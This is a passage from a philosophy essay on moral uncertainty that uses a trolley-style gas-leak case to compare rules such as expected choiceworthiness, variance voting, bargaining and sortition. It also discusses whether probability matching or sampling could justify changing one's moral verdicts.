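The threshold of 0.6 assumes that a point on U is worth as much as a point on D. For theories whose scores cannot be compared, MacAskill and colleagues propose *variance voting*, which rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean) and then takes the credence-weighted sum as before. U's scores of 10 and 0 each lie 5 from their mean, and D's scores of −15 and 0 each lie 7.5 from theirs. If we measure each score from its theory's mean and divide by these distances, pushing the switch scores +1 on U and −1 on D. Its total is 2p − 1, so the threshold is 0.5 and Ruth pushes the switch in both weeks. If we rescale over only the available options, the threshold is 0.5 in any choice between two options on which two theories disagree, however high the stakes are on either theory.

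Variance voting can favour a compromise when there is a third option. Suppose the visitor can also vent the gas into a corridor, which will save four of the five workers and injure a bystander without killing anyone else. This scores 8 on U and −3 on D. After rescaling, it scores 0.46 on both theories and is the best option whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Maximising expected choiceworthiness on the original scores also favours it, for p between about 0.27 and 0.86. Under either method, the drift from 0.58 to 0.62 no longer changes the verdict. Ruth's verdict flipped partly because she had only two options, as participants in most dilemma experiments do.

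In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose a rule designed to produce compromise. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, so in the first week Ruth has 58 delegates for U and 42 for D. The delegates bargain and then vote. Under *proportional chances voting*, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so a majority has reason to bargain with a minority that might win. Without a deal, pushing the switch has a 58% chance of winning and leaving it has a 42% chance. This lottery is worth 5.8 on average by U's scores and −8.7 by D's. Venting the gas is worth 8 by U's scores and −3 by D's, so all the delegates should vote for it.

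Newberry and Ord do not want people to act on such a lottery, because an option with very little support might win. In their version, the delegates bargain believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. If Ruth can only push the switch or leave it, the delegates have nothing to bargain over, and she pushes it in both weeks.

### Dividing resources

Some moral choices involve money or time, which people can divide. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Her credence is 0.6 in the first theory and 0.4 in the second, and on each theory a dollar is worth five times as much given to the favoured cause as to the other. To maximise expected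 choiceworthiness, she must give everything to deworming. If her credence in the first theory fell slightly below 0.5, she would have to give everything to soup kitchens.

Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money 60–40. In their *Moral Marketplace Theory*, each moral theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals. Under this rule, a drift in her credence from 0.58 to 0.62 moves only 4% of the money.

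Deals matter when dividing the money between the theories would waste it. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. Without a deal, half her money goes to a fertility programme and half to contraception, and the effects cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories, so the representatives agree to spend everything on those. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose between possible deals with the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Splitting the money gives each side a gain of 0. If spending it all on nets gives each side a gain of 3, the product is 9.

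When an option cannot be divided, each representative instead gets a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the person's credence in the theory it represents. In a case adapted from theirs, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves the animals inside and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 10 canaries. The person is evenly split between a theory on which all the animals count equally and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. If saving a giraffe is worth 1, an even lottery between saving the canaries and saving the giraffes is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8.5, so both representatives do better by agreeing to it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would instead mean saving the canaries, which is worth 12.5 on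 average across the two theories, compared with 12.25 for blocking neither shaft.

If the representatives cannot agree, Kaczmarek and colleagues allow the person either to hold the lottery or to take the option most likely to win it. They disagree among themselves about whether it is acceptable to leave such a choice to chance. The table applies the modern rules to Ruth.

| Rule | p = 0.58 | p = 0.62 | Either week, if she can also vent the gas |
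|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Push | Push | Push |
| My Favourite Option | Push | Push | Push |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Leave | Push | Vent |
| Variance voting over the available options | Push | Push | Vent |
| Parliament, decided by most votes | Push | Push | Vent |
| Marketplace, with a lottery | Push with a 58% chance | Push with a 62% chance | Vent |
| Marketplace, without a lottery | Push | Push | Vent |
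| Marketplace, if she were dividing money | 58% to U's cause | 62% to U's cause | Does not apply |

Only the lottery could make Ruth change her answer while her credences, her options and the scores all stay the same.

### When the options change

Some rules also produce inconsistent choices when a person's credences stay fixed. In the earlier case, Ruth had a credence of one third in each of three theories. For each pair of options, two of the three theories agreed, ranking sealing the leak above diverting the gas, diverting above leaving, and leaving above sealing. Under My Favourite Option, she would make all three of those choices every time. Her choices would be cyclic, and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain them, because the sum in the triangle inequality would be 2 and the limit is 1. So a person who followed this rule perfectly would fail a test that someone switching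 at random between theories would pass.

A parliament that votes on each pair separately has the same problem, which Newberry and Ord call a major theoretical defect. Combining decisions reduces the problem, because delegates can concede on questions they care less about. But settling everything at once would require the parliament to plan a whole life, which no one can do.

Whether a person makes decisions together or separately can change the recommendation. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss an example from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is evenly split between two theories that disagree on both questions, and each theory puts much more weight on a different question. If she decides both together, the theories' representatives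 trade, and each wins on the question its theory weights more heavily. If she decides them separately, each choice is a coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any way of grouping decisions seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that an option should be any plan the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both at once, so she should. However, what she can decide on at once may depend on how tired or distracted she is, so her verdicts could still vary from day to day.

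### Comparing the scores of rival theories

The most common objection to maximising expected choiceworthiness is that theories have no shared unit. Doubling all of D's scores would not change how it ranks any options or gambles, but it would raise Ruth's threshold from 0.6 to 0.75. Unless something fixes the scale, she cannot know how high her credence must be. Some moral views have no scores. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of the Ten Commandments, a list of rules with no measure of how bad it is to break each one.

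Even when two theories seem to value something equally, we may not be able to use it to compare them. Utilitarians and *prioritarians*, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, agree that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one. MacAskill and colleagues show why this does not give us a common unit. Suppose a drug will give people nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For someone aged 16, the nine years are worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. For someone aged 64, they are still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

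Sepielli thinks the way people become uncertain sometimes settles the comparison. He describes a student who learns about factory farming and begins to suspect it is as bad as cruelty to humans. She concludes that factory farming might be terrible, not that cruelty to humans might be fairly harmless. The badness of cruelty to humans stays fixed in her mind, so it can serve as a common unit. This argument is convincing for a person who doubts one part of her moral outlook, but less so for Ruth, whose two theories disagree about what makes acts wrong.

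Variance voting is meant for these harder cases. MacAskill and colleagues justify it as a way of giving equally credible theories equal influence. They developed it to improve on a proposal by Ted Lockhart, who treated the best options on every theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad. Applied to all possible options, that proposal would make telling a lie, on a theory that forbids all lies, as bad as forcing 10 billion people into lives of agony might be on a version of utilitarianism. Someone with 1% credence in the first theory would then have to tell a murderer the truth about where her family is hiding.

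Sepielli objects that nobody can treat a theory unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues accept this where real comparisons exist, but argue that where none exist, people need a procedure that does not favour either theory. Their own method also requires an arbitrary decision about how much weight each option gets, because it calculates a variance over infinitely many possible options. Bargaining avoids the problem because multiplying one side's scores by ten multiplies every possible product of gains by ten, so the best deal stays the same.

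Makins suggests that people should ask themselves how much they would want each option if a given theory were true. A person's answers would be easy to compare because they would all be on one scale, that of the person's own desires. But Ruth's verdict could then also change with her desires, which may vary from day to day as much as her credences do. If in the second week she minded a little less about turning a threat onto a bystander, supposing that to be wrong, her threshold could fall below 0.58, reversing her verdict with no change in her credences.

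### Domination by high-stakes theories

When stakes count, an unlikely theory can outweigh all the others. If pushing the switch scored −1,000,000 on D, Ruth would have to leave it alone unless her credence in D was below about 1 in 100,000. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any animal, even a tiny insect by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Hardly anyone believes this, but a very small credence in it could determine most of what a person does.

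Under domination, moderate changes in Ruth's credences would no longer affect her verdicts. But whether she should push the switch could depend on whether her credence in an extreme theory is 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 200,000, and nobody can tell such credences apart.

We could ignore theories with very low credences, but any cutoff seems arbitrary, and small risks add up when people ignore them repeatedly. We could instead limit how high or low a score can go, but then saving additional lives would eventually add almost nothing to the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents an argument that small chances of huge benefits should get their full weight. Suppose we can either help one person for certain, picked at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person has better prospects under the second option, so it seems better overall,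 even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that some supposed cases of domination come from applying the rule carelessly. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. Even a slight credence in his argument may seem to require giving, since giving is surely permissible. But people should also have some credence in the view that they have more reason to spend the money on themselves. Using an estimate that saving a child's life costs $3,200, MacAskill and colleagues roughly calculate that a person should give if her credence in Singer's view is at least 10%, and may keep the money if it is below 1%. This shows that a small credence in a demanding view need not settle what a person should do, but it does not help with theories whose stakes are far higher.

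Bargaining makes it less likely that one theory will dominate, because a theory's share of delegates or money does not grow when more is at stake under it. The drawback is that, according to a result by Nick Beckstead that Newberry and Ord cite, every way of handling uncertainty either gives too much weight to tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, is far too timid about them, or produces intransitive choices.

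### Uncertainty about the rule itself

If p is 0.58, Ruth should push the switch according to My Favourite Theory, but leave it according to maximising expected choiceworthiness. She may be unsure which rule is right, then unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on without end. She could therefore change her verdict while her credences in U and D stayed the same, if she found one rule more convincing in the first week and the other in the second.

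Brian Weatherson, a philosopher who rejects the search for such rules, thinks the regress is fatal to it. MacAskill and colleagues answer that people can be uncertain at any given level without being uncertain at every level, and that people can consider only a few levels. They suggest using the rule at the first level where the person has no doubts. Sepielli adds that people who doubt their rules for acting on uncertain facts face the same regress, so the regress is not a special objection to rules about moral uncertainty. He also expects that rules at higher and higher levels will tend to agree about what to do. Philip Trammell has shown that they will under moderately strong assumptions. If the rules agree, Ruth could be certain which act to choose while remaining unsure why. Sepielli concedes that some people may find no such agreement and have to act without guidance.

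### The view that moral uncertainty does not matter

Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman think that a person's doubts about basic moral principles do not affect what she ought to do. Whatever her credences, Ruth ought to leave the switch alone in both weeks if D is true and push it in both weeks if U is true. On this view, the shift from 0.58 to 0.62 could explain why she changed her answer but could not justify the change.

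Weatherson argues that good people care about things like other people's welfare, and that caring about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, is a kind of fetish. MacAskill and colleagues reply that moral uncertainty does not require this motive, since someone who cares about both kindness and honesty may not know which matters more in a particular case. Weatherson allows that a person may avoid an act because it might be cowardly.

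Harman argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, sincerely believing in a terrible morality would excuse terrible acts. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone does not excuse anyone, but they distinguish fanatics from people like Susan, who has considered all the evidence and arguments available to her, still does not know what is right, and chooses the option that avoids a grave wrong.

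Weatherson also compares morality with self-interest. Bob can stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows he won't enjoy the art, but thinks there is a small chance that seeing beautiful things is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and colleagues suspect that this is because Bob could spend the time on something more enjoyable. They think that if he had two equally long and easy routes home, and one passed beautiful buildings, he should take that one.

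Their most direct argument is about Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that eating a person would be wrong, but unsure whether chickens count as persons. She does not know whether her doubt is about the factual question of what chickens can experience or the moral question of what makes something a person. If only factual doubts matter, she may need to find out which kind she has before deciding whether to eat the chicken, and she might have reason to spend a lot of time and money doing so. MacAskill and colleagues find this bizarre. Harman and Weatherson could accept it, since they do not claim that people can always work out what they ought to do. But Ruth cannot follow the advice to act on the true theory, because she does not know which theory is true.

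## Is it ever rational to vary one's answer in proportion to one's doubts?

Under most rules for moral uncertainty, Ruth should keep giving the same answer for as long as her credences stay the same. *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead proposes choosing a moral theory by lot, so her answer can vary. Each theory gets a share of the numbers between 0 and 100 equal to her credence in it. She then draws a random number and follows the theory whose range it falls in. In the post's example, the credences are 1% in Kantian ethics, 30.42% in average utilitarianism (which aims at the highest average happiness) and 68.58% in total utilitarianism (which aims at the highest total). The number drawn is 31, which falls in the range for average utilitarianism, from 1 to 31.42, so that is the theory to follow.

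The post suggests that she might draw again whenever her credences change, or at fixed intervals such as every day. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.6 in U, the theory that favours pushing the switch, and 0.4 in D, the theory that forbids it. If she draws every day, there is a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) that her verdicts on the switch on any two days will conflict. If she draws only when her credences change, she could give the same verdict for years and then reverse it after a tiny change in her credences.

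The model avoids several problems with the rules in the previous section. A theory with 50% credence does not shut out one with 49%. Dividing a theory into two versions does not change their combined chance of being drawn. The model does not require comparing scores across theories, and a far-fetched theory with enormous stakes gets only its tiny share of the draws. The lottery in the Moral Marketplace Theory has similar advantages, but it lets the theories bargain before the draw. Under the sortition model, Ruth would never vent the gas into the corridor, because neither U nor D ranks that option first.

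The model's author thought from the start that some version of maximising expected choiceworthiness was probably better. Two years later, the author and collaborators identified a serious flaw. If the draw lands on a theory that is indifferent between punching someone and not punching them, the model permits the punch, even if every other theory the person takes seriously condemns it. A second draw could break such ties, but it would not help if the first theory slightly favoured the punch. A commenter on the original post gives a similar example, in which someone evenly split between average and total utilitarianism is considering a policy that scores +5 on the first and −100 on the second. Doing nothing scores 0 on both. Under the model, this person would adopt the policy half the time. The author and collaborators considered several repairs, one of which removes the randomness, partly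 because people who decide at random are hard to coordinate with.

### What matching costs

Following each theory as often as one believes it to be right is a form of probability matching, a habit psychologists know from simple guessing games. Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, describe a game in which a green light comes on 70% of the time and a red light 30% of the time, in random order. People tend to predict green about 70% of the time, which makes them right about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They would be right 70% of the time if they always predicted green.

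The same calculation applies to Ruth. If she matches, she follows the correct theory with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If she always follows U, the figure is 60%. In general, if the likelier of two theories has a credence of p, matching lowers the chance of being right by

(2p − 1)(1 − p)

This loss is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when p is 0.75. It falls to 8 points when p is 0.6 and to 4.5 points when p is 0.55. So matching loses little when a person is almost evenly divided, which is also when people's answers vary most.

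Koehler and James point out that whenever a matcher predicts red, she accepts a lower chance of the same prize. Some matchers agree that this is a mistake. In one experiment, participants saw ten pairs of cups, each with one green cup and one red. In each pair, the roll of a die with seven green faces and three red ones had determined which cup hid a coin. The two most common strategies were matching and always guessing green. Before they learned the results, participants compared the two strategies, and more than 40% of those who had matched judged the other better. In a second study, people who made this comparison before playing were less likely to match. Koehler and James think that matching comes to mind first, because people expect about seven greens in ten rolls and so make seven green guesses.

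Ethics differs importantly from this game because rolls of a die are independent, while a theory that is right about one choice is right about every other choice of exactly the same type, as Lloyd (2022) observes in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. Suppose Ruth faces the gas leak 100 times with the same credences.

| What she does | Right choices if U is true | Right choices if D is true | Average, given her credences |
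|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows U | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Matches | About 60 | About 40 | 52 |
| Always follows D | 0 | 100 | 40 |

Over a thousand coloured lights, someone who always predicts the likelier colour is almost certain to beat someone who matches. Ruth cannot be so confident that following U will beat matching, because there is a 40% chance that it will make all her choices wrong. Lloyd uses this difference against the argument that people should treat moral doubts like doubts about facts and maximise expected choiceworthiness. The difference alone does not justify matching. Following U still gives Ruth the better chance of being right each time she chooses, so a defender of matching has to show that she gains something else from it.

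*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports Gaissmaier and Schooler's argument that matching may be smart where outcomes might follow a pattern. Someone looking for a pattern has to guess red sometimes, and if she finds one she may be right every time. But which of U and D is true does not change from one judgement to the next, so Ruth will find no pattern by judging the same case repeatedly. She may find one by comparing different cases, which could justify different answers to the switch and the footbridge, but not two different answers to the switch.

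### Paying to change course

Matching does even worse when changing course has a price. Another commenter on the sortition post imagines two envelopes, one containing $10 and the other fake money. You pay $1 for an envelope and then get 100 chances to swap for another dollar each time. You think it 55% likely that the money is in the first envelope. If you take that one and keep it, you gain $4.50 on average, and even keeping the other gains you $3.50. But if you choose afresh at every opportunity, in proportion to your credences, you will swap about half the time and spend around $50 to win at most $10.

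Someone replied that the analogy fails because ethics has no fixed prize. The stakes depend on which theory the person has drawn, so there is no neutral measure of the loss. The commenter then changed the example to avoid needing one. Suppose each swap is slightly wrong according to both theories, and making more than ten is worse, on both, than ending up with either envelope. A person who keeps swapping then does worse by the standards of every theory she takes seriously. This version seems to me decisive against frequent draws in such cases.

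The loss depends on three features of the example: swapping has a price, all the choices affect the same final result, and the person draws often. Ruth loses nothing by changing her ratings of an imaginary gas leak. Bringing up a child or caring for a sick parent is more like the envelopes, because someone who keeps changing her mind about what she owes may fail by every standard. She can avoid the loss by drawing once and keeping to the result, but then she is no longer varying her answer.

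Rules without randomness can also lead to worse results over time, as Newberry and Ord admit of a parliament that takes decisions one by one. Lloyd gives an example in which a person evenly split between two theories has 100 units of money to spend now and will have another 100 later. The first theory's favourite cause accepts money only now, and the second's only later. If each theory controls half the money both times, the result scores 750 on each theory. If the first theory controls all the money now and the second controls it all later, the result scores 1,100 on each. So it can be rational to follow different theories on different occasions. But this is because the stakes are higher for a different theory each time, and a person who faced the first choice again would make it the same way.

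### Learning from the results

Choosing at random can be worthwhile if it produces information. Suppose a doctor has two treatments for a disease and thinks it 60% likely that A is better. If she always prescribes A, she may never discover that B is better. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm for such problems that balances using existing knowledge against searching for more. Under Thompson sampling, the doctor prescribes each treatment with the probability that it is the better one, sees who recovers, and updates the probability. At first she gives A to about 60% of patients. As results come in, the probability moves towards 0 or 1, and she prescribes the better treatment almost every time. She is matching, and some early patients receive the worse treatment as a result, but what she learns improves her later decisions.

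This only works if the results are evidence about what she doubts and if she will face similar choices again. Moral choices usually fail the first condition. If the visitor pushes the switch, one worker dies and five survive, as both U and D predicted. The two theories differ on whether that result justified the act, and the number of survivors does not settle which theory is right.

Ruth might learn something from her own reaction to pushing the switch. Suppose the probability that she would feel guilty afterwards is 0.9 if D is true and 0.8 if U is true. The figures are close because someone brought up not to kill will probably feel guilty either way. If she does feel guilty, her credence in U should fall from 0.6 to 0.48/0.84, or about 0.57. That is very little information to gain from an act that kills someone, and she could get most of it by imagining the act.

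Living by a moral theory for several years might teach her more, because she would face demands she had not foreseen, but she would have to keep to the same theory rather than draw a new one each week. Exploration also makes more sense when a doubt that seems moral is partly factual. Parents who disagree about how strict to be may be unsure which rules make children happy, and they can try different rules to find out.

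Moral information has value. Lloyd imagines an oracle that can tell a person which of two theories is true. Without the oracle, she should choose a compromise that scores 900 on both theories. The oracle's answer would let her choose the option that the true theory ranks highest, which scores 1,000, so the answer is worth up to 100 points to her. But the closest things Ruth has to an oracle are arguments, other people's objections and comparisons with other cases, and she can consult all of these without varying what she does. Russo and colleagues consider Thompson sampling a poor fit for problems that need little active exploration, and most moral questions seem to need little.

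### Spreading the risk

Someone might match to avoid being wrong about everything. In the table, Ruth has a 40% chance of making no right choices if she always follows U, but if she matches, she makes about 40 right choices even if U is false. Investors accept a lower average return for similar protection.

Whether this protection is worth having depends on how the value of right choices adds up. Suppose Ruth can plan in advance how many of the 100 choices to make by each theory. If every right choice counts equally, she should follow U all 100 times. If the value of her record grows with the square root of the number of right choices, she should follow U about 69 times. If it grows with the logarithm, so that going from 10 right choices to 20 is worth as much as going from 40 to 80, she should follow U exactly 60 times, which matches her credence. Spreading risk can therefore justify dividing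 the choices between theories, but it justifies matching only on a very specific assumption about value.

For decisions like the gas leak, even the general idea of spreading the risk is hard to defend. According to U, each time Ruth fails to push the switch, four more people die than necessary, and the hundredth failure is as bad as the first. According to D, each push wrongs another person. Choosing differently in other cases doesn't help any of these people. Ruth's only reason to spread the risk would be to avoid being wrong every time, which concerns her more than the workers.

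The case for dividing a donation is better when extra money does less and less good. A charity may spend its first million on its best projects and its second on weaker ones, so a donor can do more good by supporting two charities. She can also divide her money between the causes that different theories favour because she thinks each theory deserves some influence. Lloyd acknowledges that a similar habit looks like a bias when the doubts are about facts. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered one bond fund and four stock funds put only a fifth into bonds. But Lloyd finds the intuition for proportional giving much more robust on reflection.

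Dividing money is different from alternating between verdicts. A donor who gives 60% to one cause and 40% to another makes one decision, and can repeat it every year. Lloyd connects the two with a rule for resources that come in indivisible units, under which a separate lottery decides how each unit is used. If a donor with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two theories has ten equal grants to award, the first theory's share will typically miss 60% by about 15 percentage points. With 1,000 grants it will typically miss by about 1.5, so many small lotteries come close to a proportional division. But she could divide the ten grants exactly without a lottery, by awarding six to one cause and four to the other.

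A single lottery for the whole sum would be different, because one cause would be certain to get nothing and a donor who wanted to support both would fail. Lloyd notes that some bargaining methods nevertheless treat a 60% chance of giving everything to one cause as no worse than giving it 60% of the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that implausible, though Lloyd is less sure.

### Lotteries between people and between theories

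Lotteries can also be fair. *Sortition* (2025), a paper on the history of random selection, mentions their use to allocate social housing and school places without bias, to assign unpopular tasks, and to make tragic choices. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, tossing a coin gives each the same chance, and nobody has to invent a reason to prefer one.

Such a lottery needs claimants who are owed equal treatment and a good that they cannot share. Some moral decisions meet these conditions. Someone might even use a lottery in the gas leak case, giving each of the six workers an equal chance of having their room saved. The visitor would then push the switch with probability 5/6. But that probability depends on the number of workers, not on Ruth's credences in U and D.

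The sortition post instead counts the draw's fairness to theories as an advantage. Sepielli's objection that nobody can treat a theory unfairly applies here too. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless someone pushes George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. The person deciding has a credence of 10% in a theory that requires the push and 90% in one that forbids it. A lottery between the theories gives George a 10% chance of being killed by someone who is 90% sure that killing him is wrong. That is hard to defend as fairness, because George has a claim to fair treatment that the theory lacks.

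Ordinary wavering also does not work as a fair lottery. In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies, participants departed from their usual answer to the divided pairs only about one time in eight. If a participant thought two patients had equal claims, one of them would therefore have only about a one-in-eight chance of the kidney, rather than an even chance. The participant's leaning toward the other patient might also come from the kind of influence that lotteries are meant to exclude.

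### When neither option is better

A person might also vary their answer because morality leaves the choice open. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang both discuss such choices. Raz argued that some options are incommensurable, so a small improvement to one need not settle the choice between them. For example, someone might be unable to rank a career in a hospice above or below one in famine relief, even if the hospice offered an extra week's holiday. Chang thinks that such options can still be compared, and calls them *on a par*. On either view, someone who picks the hospice one day and famine relief the next may have made no mistake.

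Some real moral choices are probably like this, so the condition is easier to meet than the one for exploration. But the defence covers Ruth's choices, not her verdicts. She said that the visitor should push the switch and, a week later, that the visitor should not. If neither option is better, both answers are wrong, and she should have said each time that either would be permissible. The defence also gives her credences no role. It would apply even if she were certain that two careers were on a par, and it would give her no more reason to pick between them 60–40 than 90–10.

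Even permissible choices can combine badly. Suppose Ruth has the hospice job with the extra week's holiday. She swaps it for the job in famine relief, and later swaps that for a hospice job without the extra week. Neither swap was a mistake on its own, but she has given up a week's holiday for nothing. To avoid this, she has to remember her earlier choices and let them limit her later ones.

### Random acts and random judgements

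Someone who randomises on purpose sets the odds, uses a device that nobody can influence, and can tell other people what to expect. Ruth did none of these things. The sortition post lists the need for dice or a computer as a drawback, because people cannot choose randomly in their heads. Ruth's odds of approving of the switch may depend on her mood or what she read that morning, and need not be close to her credences.

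Even if the odds happened to match, she would miss most of the benefits unless she noticed that she was varying her answers. A doctor who forgets which treatment she gave learns nothing from the patient's recovery. A donor who does not know where her money went cannot tell whether she has divided it sensibly. Other people would still find her harder to cooperate with and might form the wrong impression if they met her on an unusual day.

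A further limit of deliberate randomising is that it changes what a person should do but not what she should believe. A doctor in a clinical trial who assigns a patient to treatment A by lot does not come to think that A is better. Likewise, if Ruth draws a number that selects D, then under the sortition model she should leave the switch alone. But the draw was no more likely to select D if D is true than if it is false, so it is not evidence for D. Her credence in U should still be 0.6, and if someone asks whether pushing the switch is right, she should still say that it probably is.

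Answering a question is also an act, which complicates matters when the only possible answers are yes and no. If 100 people with Ruth's credences all answered according to the likelier theory, a survey would show unanimous approval and no sign of their doubts. If they matched their answers to their credences, about 60 would approve, which would represent those credences well. But this helps only a reader who sees many answers and knows how people chose them, because even that reader would learn very little from Ruth's answer alone. On Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's seven-point scale, she could express her doubt better by choosing a rating close to the midpoint in both weeks.

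## Could limited thinking time or natural selection favour variable judgement?

Because Ruth did not decide to vary her answers, someone could defend her by showing that both came from a good method of judging, without showing that varying them is a good policy. Such a method would save time and usually give the better answer, but occasionally give a different one. Saving time matters because people make many moral judgements every day and cannot deliberate at length about each.

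### Consulting a few considerations

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) describe such a method in *One and Done?*, and it would explain a puzzle about everyday predictions. When people learn that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and predict its total baking time, their median answer is close to the best possible estimate, but individual answers are spread out much like real baking times. Someone who weighed every possibility would give the best estimate each time. Vul and colleagues infer that people think of one or a few possible baking times, with likelier times coming to mind more often, and base their answer on those. Statisticians call this *sampling* and use it when there are too many possibilities to examine one by one. For example, just six variables can cause one another in more than 3 million different ways.

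Ruth would be sampling if she judged the gas leak case by the considerations that came to mind, such as the five workers or the one who was safe until someone pushed a switch, instead of weighing every consideration. Suppose she has a credence of 0.7 that pushing the switch is right, and each consideration that comes to mind has the same probability of favouring it. If she consults one consideration, she approves 70% of the time. If she consults three and follows the majority, she approves 78% of the time, because all three favour pushing 34% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two do 44% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With five considerations, she approves 84% of the time.

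These are her chances of choosing the option she has more reason to think right, which are higher than her chances of being right. If she chooses that option with probability q, she is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is 58% with one consideration, 61% with three, 63% with five and only 70% even with unlimited thought. Someone who consults a single consideration is therefore probability matching, though she uses no randomising device and doesn't intend to match.

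The first consideration improves accuracy the most. If cases of every degree of certainty from 50% to 100% are equally common, as Vul and colleagues assume, someone who guesses is right 50% of the time, and someone who consults one consideration is right 67% of the time. Three considerations raise the figure to 70%, five to 71%, and unlimited thought to 75%.

### When to stop thinking

More thought takes time that Ruth could spend on other cases. Suppose each consideration takes her five seconds, and she gains a point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong answer. The table shows her average score per hour with a credence of 0.7 in every case, when the rest of the work on each case takes either 15 seconds or a minute.

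| Considerations | Chooses the likelier option | Is right | Points per hour, 15-second cases | Points per hour, one-minute cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 28.8 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 27.3 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 84% | 63% | 24.3 | 11.4 |
| 7 | 87% | 65% | 21.5 | 11.3 |

For short cases, she should stop after one consideration, because the extra cases she gets through more than make up for her extra mistakes. For longer cases, a few more seconds make little difference to the total time, so she should consult five. When Vul and colleagues averaged over all degrees of certainty, one sample was best whenever drawing a sample took more than about a tenth of the time needed for everything else. They think this ratio is realistic for many laboratory tasks.

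The argument works when there are many cases, time is short and mistakes do little harm. Someone filling in a questionnaire about imaginary gas leaks is in roughly that position, so answering with the first thing that comes to mind may be sensible. A hospital committee that decides who gets a kidney has far fewer cases, and its mistakes harm other people. The calculation also includes only the judge's own score. If thinking for another minute would make Ruth less likely to approve of a wrongful killing, being able to judge three more cases in that time is a weak reason for her to stop sooner.

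If people sample sensibly, they should consult more considerations when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this by comparing 25 earlier studies of probability matching. They used how often participants chose the more likely option to estimate how many samples they were taking. This estimate rose with the amount of money that matching would cost (r = 0.61, on logarithmic scales). However, they calculated both quantities partly from the same probabilities, which may have produced some of the correlation, and only cents were at stake.

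Small samples are also dangerous when an unlikely outcome would be terrible. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, in which someone who imagines a single outcome will usually imagine surviving. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that an act is gravely wrong and a 90% chance that it is harmless. If she samples one consideration, she has a 90% chance of overlooking the danger. If she samples five, the chance is still 59% (0.9⁵). Vul and colleagues suggest that people might compensate by thinking of extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. This could make them more careful, but it could also let far-fetched moral theories dominate their judgements.

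### Where the variation comes from

Ruth might also have changed her answer because she misread the question or clicked on the wrong number. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that much of the variation in people's answers arises while they work out what to say. When people choose twice between the same two gambles with similar average values, they reverse about 25% of their choices.

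People are much more consistent when one gamble is better in every respect. Suppose gamble A offers a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, and gamble B offers a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. In choices of this kind, people were inconsistent only 2% of the time in one study and 5% in another. If they were just pressing the wrong key, they would be as inconsistent here as in other choices. Noise also doesn't seem to just blur the value of each gamble, because A and B are worth fairly similar amounts on average (£5.50 and £4.50), so blurring would probably cause more inconsistency than this. Every sensible way of weighing money against risk favours A, so people could weigh them differently each time and still choose A. Similarly, if the visitor could save all six workers with no downside, every consideration that occurred to Ruth would favour doing so, and her answer would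 be stable.

Sanborn and colleagues propose that the mind samples in small steps, moving from one hypothesis to a similar one, like someone trying to find the highest point of a landscape in the dark. Someone who only ever walks uphill may get stuck on a small hill, but an occasional random step down may lead to a higher one. They therefore regard the randomness as a feature of human thought rather than a fault. They support their proposal with studies in which people tried to press a key at fixed intervals, such as every three seconds, 1,000 times. Neighbouring intervals resembled each other, and most changes between them were small but a few were very large. A sampling method that takes mostly small steps and a few big jumps produces similar patterns.

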